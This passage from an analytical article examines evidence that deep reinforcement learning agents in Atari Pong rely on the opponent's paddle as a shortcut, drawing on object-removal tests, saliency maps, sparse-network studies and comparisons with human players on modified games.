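IMPALA is a clear exception. It played only moderately well to begin with, but its score fell by just three points, so not every Pong agent learns the shortcut. The researchers suggest that several features of its training may explain this, but they did not test them separately. Its larger network might also be responsible, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the PPO agents used the same kind of network.

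Object-centric masks, which black out everything except the objects, also reduced the drop in score. A PPO agent's score fell from 18 to 12 when the masks kept the original pixels inside the objects' boxes, and from 19 to 12 when the boxes were plain white.

### Removing the opponent from the inputs

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from their list of objects and retraining them. These agents averaged 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for those that could see the opponent, which shows that an agent can win without knowing where its opponent is. They also played well when the opponent was invisible, but this was guaranteed because their inputs were the same either way.

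The agent can score by hitting the ball with the end of its paddle. The paddle is 16 pixels high, and only the outer three pixels at each end send the ball off so steeply that the opponent often can't reach it. A ball that hits the middle leaves at a flat angle and is easy to return.

This also means that "it follows the opponent's paddle" only partly describes the original agents' strategy. An agent that always centered its paddle on the ball would return nearly every shot but win few points. The best agents must offset their paddles by a few pixels, and neither the traced decision nor the scores show how they choose the offset.

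The researchers also tried giving agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle near the ball's height. At the start of training, this made winning shots more frequent, from about one every 2,230 steps to one every 820. The trained agents did not rely on the opponent, so agents can avoid the shortcut without having anything hidden from them.

### Why the maps could not settle it

An invented rule shows how a map can correctly mark what matters and still leave the strategy open. Heights are in pixels from the top of the screen, and a positive score moves the paddle up:

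$$\text{up} = 0.4\,(y_{\text{own}} - y_{\text{ball}}) + 0.6\,(y_{\text{own}} - y_{\text{opponent}})$$

With the agent's paddle at 80, the ball at 60 and the opponent at 62, the score is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 18 = 18.8. The paddle correctly moves up towards the ball.

Suppose that erasing an object removes its term from the rule, and that saliency is half the squared change in the score. The ball's saliency is ½ × 8² = 32, and the opponent's is ½ × 10.8² = 58.3. The agent's own paddle also affects the score because its height appears in both terms. The saliency map therefore marks the ball and both paddles, as the published maps did.

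An agent that subtracted the second term instead of adding it would produce the same saliency map. Its score would be 8 − 10.8 = −2.8, so its paddle would move down, but the two saliencies would still be 32 and 58.3. Keeping the signs would distinguish the two rules, but it would not reveal the shortcut, because in the original frame the ball and the opponent both push the paddle up, which is the correct direction.

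Watching the agent play would not help much either. The paddle stops when the score reaches zero, which happens at

$$y_{\text{own}} = 0.4\,y_{\text{ball}} + 0.6\,y_{\text{opponent}}$$

In the original frame this is 61.2, about one pixel from the ball. But if the opponent is frozen at 110, the score becomes 8 + 0.6 × (80 − 110) = −10. The paddle moves the wrong way and stops at 90, which is 30 pixels below the ball.

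| | Original frame | Opponent frozen at 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "up" | 18.8 | −10 |
| Saliency of the ball | 32 | 32 |
| Saliency of the opponent | 58.3 | 162 |
| Where the paddle stops (ball at 60) | 61.2 | 90 |

The map of the frozen frame still marks the same three objects. The agent's rule becomes clear from the direction its paddle moves once the ball and the opponent's paddle are far apart.

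The rule also shows why hiding the opponent is harder to interpret than freezing it. The effect of hiding depends on how the agent represents a missing object. If a missing opponent contributed nothing, the score would be 8 and the paddle would still move the right way. If the agent instead read the missing opponent's height as 0, the score would be 8 + 0.6 × 80 = 56, and the agent would behave as if the opponent were at the top of the screen.

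### The same shortcut in other versions of Pong

Signs of the problem appeared three years before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. For *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), Neuwirth and Riley built their own version of Pong so that people could play against a trained agent. They programmed two opponents. One always tracked the ball, while the other tracked it only when it was approaching and otherwise moved randomly.

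Agents trained against the first opponent often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. Against the second opponent or a person, they did no better than random play. Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. Agents trained against the second opponent, whose paddle was a less reliable indicator, never scored more than 15 points, even after 10,000 rounds.

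The researchers then trained an agent with a ball 6 pixels wide instead of 2. It outperformed their other agents and could compete with people. This supports the idea that agents rely on the opponent's paddle when the ball is hard to see, although a bigger ball may also make the game easier to learn in other ways.

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained agents that received six exact numbers: the heights of both paddles and the ball's position and velocity in two dimensions. These agents still used the opponent's height even though nothing in their input flickered, so poor visibility cannot be the whole explanation.

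They found this by making the network small enough to inspect. Their method gives each unit a position on a plane and penalises every connection according to its weight $w$ and length $d$:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum \log\bigl((d - 0.95)\,|w| + 1\bigr)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lengths between neighbouring layers range from 1 to about 1.41, so a weight of 1 adds about eight times as much penalty on the longest connection as on the shortest. During training, the method also swaps units to shorten important connections, and later deletes weights close to zero.

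One of the resulting networks had 37 weights and averaged 21 points. It is small enough to draw as a diagram with named inputs, unlike the networks with tens of thousands of unlabelled weights. The sparse networks kept strong connections to the height of the opponent's paddle even though training penalised every connection, so this input was probably useful during training. When Soligo and colleagues removed the input and retrained the agents, performance fell only slightly.

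A strong connection shows that the network uses the opponent's height, but not how it uses it. An agent might use it as a substitute for the ball's height, or to aim at the side the opponent has left open. The small loss after retraining suggests that aiming was not very important against this opponent.

### What this means for the kill shot

Greydanus and colleagues interpreted their Pong agent's "kill shot" as a memorised series of moves. An agent could also play without watching the ball by following the opponent's paddle, but this explanation does not fit their saliency map well, because the map apparently showed as little saliency on the opponent as on the ball.

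The two accounts concern different agents, and both could be right. In both, the agent exploits a predictable opponent. Hiding the opponent from the start of a rally could test the two accounts on the older agent. An agent that has memorised a series of moves should play as before, while one that follows the opponent should miss the ball. If the agent still hit the ball, changing the ball's path would show whether it was tracking the ball or repeating a fixed series.

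### Simplified games and human players

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extends the search for shortcuts to 17 Atari games, using about 30 changes to the games, most of them meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. If a changed game is no harder for people but an agent's score collapses, added difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop.

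To check the difficulty, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one change each. The main text gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants. According to the appendix, 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions, so 128 appears to be correct. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the changed version for 15 minutes each.

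People improved in 13 of the 15 games. The agents' scores mostly fell, as these examples show:

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
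| Seaquest, enemies removed | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Ms. Pacman, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

IMPALA lost more than half its performance, measured as score above random play, in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel agents generally did worse. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in nine of the games. They have an advantage when only colours change, because their decisions don't have to depend on pixel values. Removing the opponent from a SCoBot's inputs also prevents its decisions in Pong from depending on the opponent's position.

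The comparison with people is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. In Pong, the human participants improved from an average of −15.2 in the normal game to −12.2 against the frozen opponent. The PPO agent scored far higher than they did in the normal game but fell to −15 against the frozen opponent, which is close to the participants' normal score.

People always played the changed version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, whereas the agents could no longer learn. The published example of the instructions, for Freeway, included notice that the cars would be stopped. These conditions are reasonable for checking that a change does not make a game too hard, but they probably exaggerate how well people adapt without help.

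The shifted shields in Space Invaders are the most puzzling case because the change is so small that, according to the researchers, people often do not notice it. Moving the shields one pixel to the right reduced the DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314, and moving them three pixels reduced it to 475. PPO's score rose from 1,406 to 1,533 with the smaller shift and fell to 1,158 with the larger one.

The DQN may have used the shields as landmarks for where to stand or when to fire. The scores alone can't confirm this or show whether either agent aims at individual aliens.

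### Wrong reason or unfamiliar input?

The researchers take these failures as evidence that the agents had learned to act for the wrong reasons, but the failures in some games have a simpler explanation. A Kangaroo agent that earns its points by punching monkeys has nothing to punch once they are gone. Its score of 0 shows that it never learned to rescue the baby kangaroo, but it doesn't show that the agent misreads the screen. Recolouring can also affect an agent and a person differently, because an object that is obvious in colour may be faint in the greyscale frames that most of these agents receive.

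Hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong changes nothing else on the screen, so if the agent then plays much worse, the image of that paddle must have been affecting its actions. This rules out the explanation that the agent only tracks the ball, regardless of why it plays worse.

The test without the left paddle does not prove that the agent was using the opponent as a substitute for the ball. The agent had never had to return a ball with that paddle missing, and the change itself might have disrupted its play. Neuwirth and Riley mention this possibility for their own agents, which often did worse against new opponents because they faced situations that had not come up in training.

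Freezing the opponent is a better test because every object on the screen still looks normal. But a motionless paddle far from the ball is also unusual. The human results suggest that the changed game is probably no harder, but they do not answer this objection, because people have experience with many games and moving objects, while the agent has seen only one game.

Smaller changes would distinguish between the two explanations. An experimenter could save game states in which the ball is approaching, shift the opponent's paddle by 2, 5 or 10 pixels, and measure where the agent's paddle goes. Shifts this small should stay closer to what the agent saw in training, since the opponent normally lags slightly behind the ball. Under the invented rule, the agent's paddle would move 0.6 pixels in the same direction for every pixel of the shift. We would not expect such consistent errors from a confused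 agent.

Recolouring the opponent's paddle without changing its position would also be a useful control. If this hurts the agent's performance as much as freezing the paddle does, the agent is probably reacting to unfamiliar images. If only the paddle's position affects performance, the shortcut is the better explanation.

The evidence that agents follow the opponent's paddle is strong for the SCoBots, because their decision path shows that they compare the two paddles. The evidence for pixel agents is less direct. It comes from their failures on the same tests and from results on other versions of Pong. A cautious conclusion is that most of the pixel agents tested play well only when they can see an opponent that moves with the ball.
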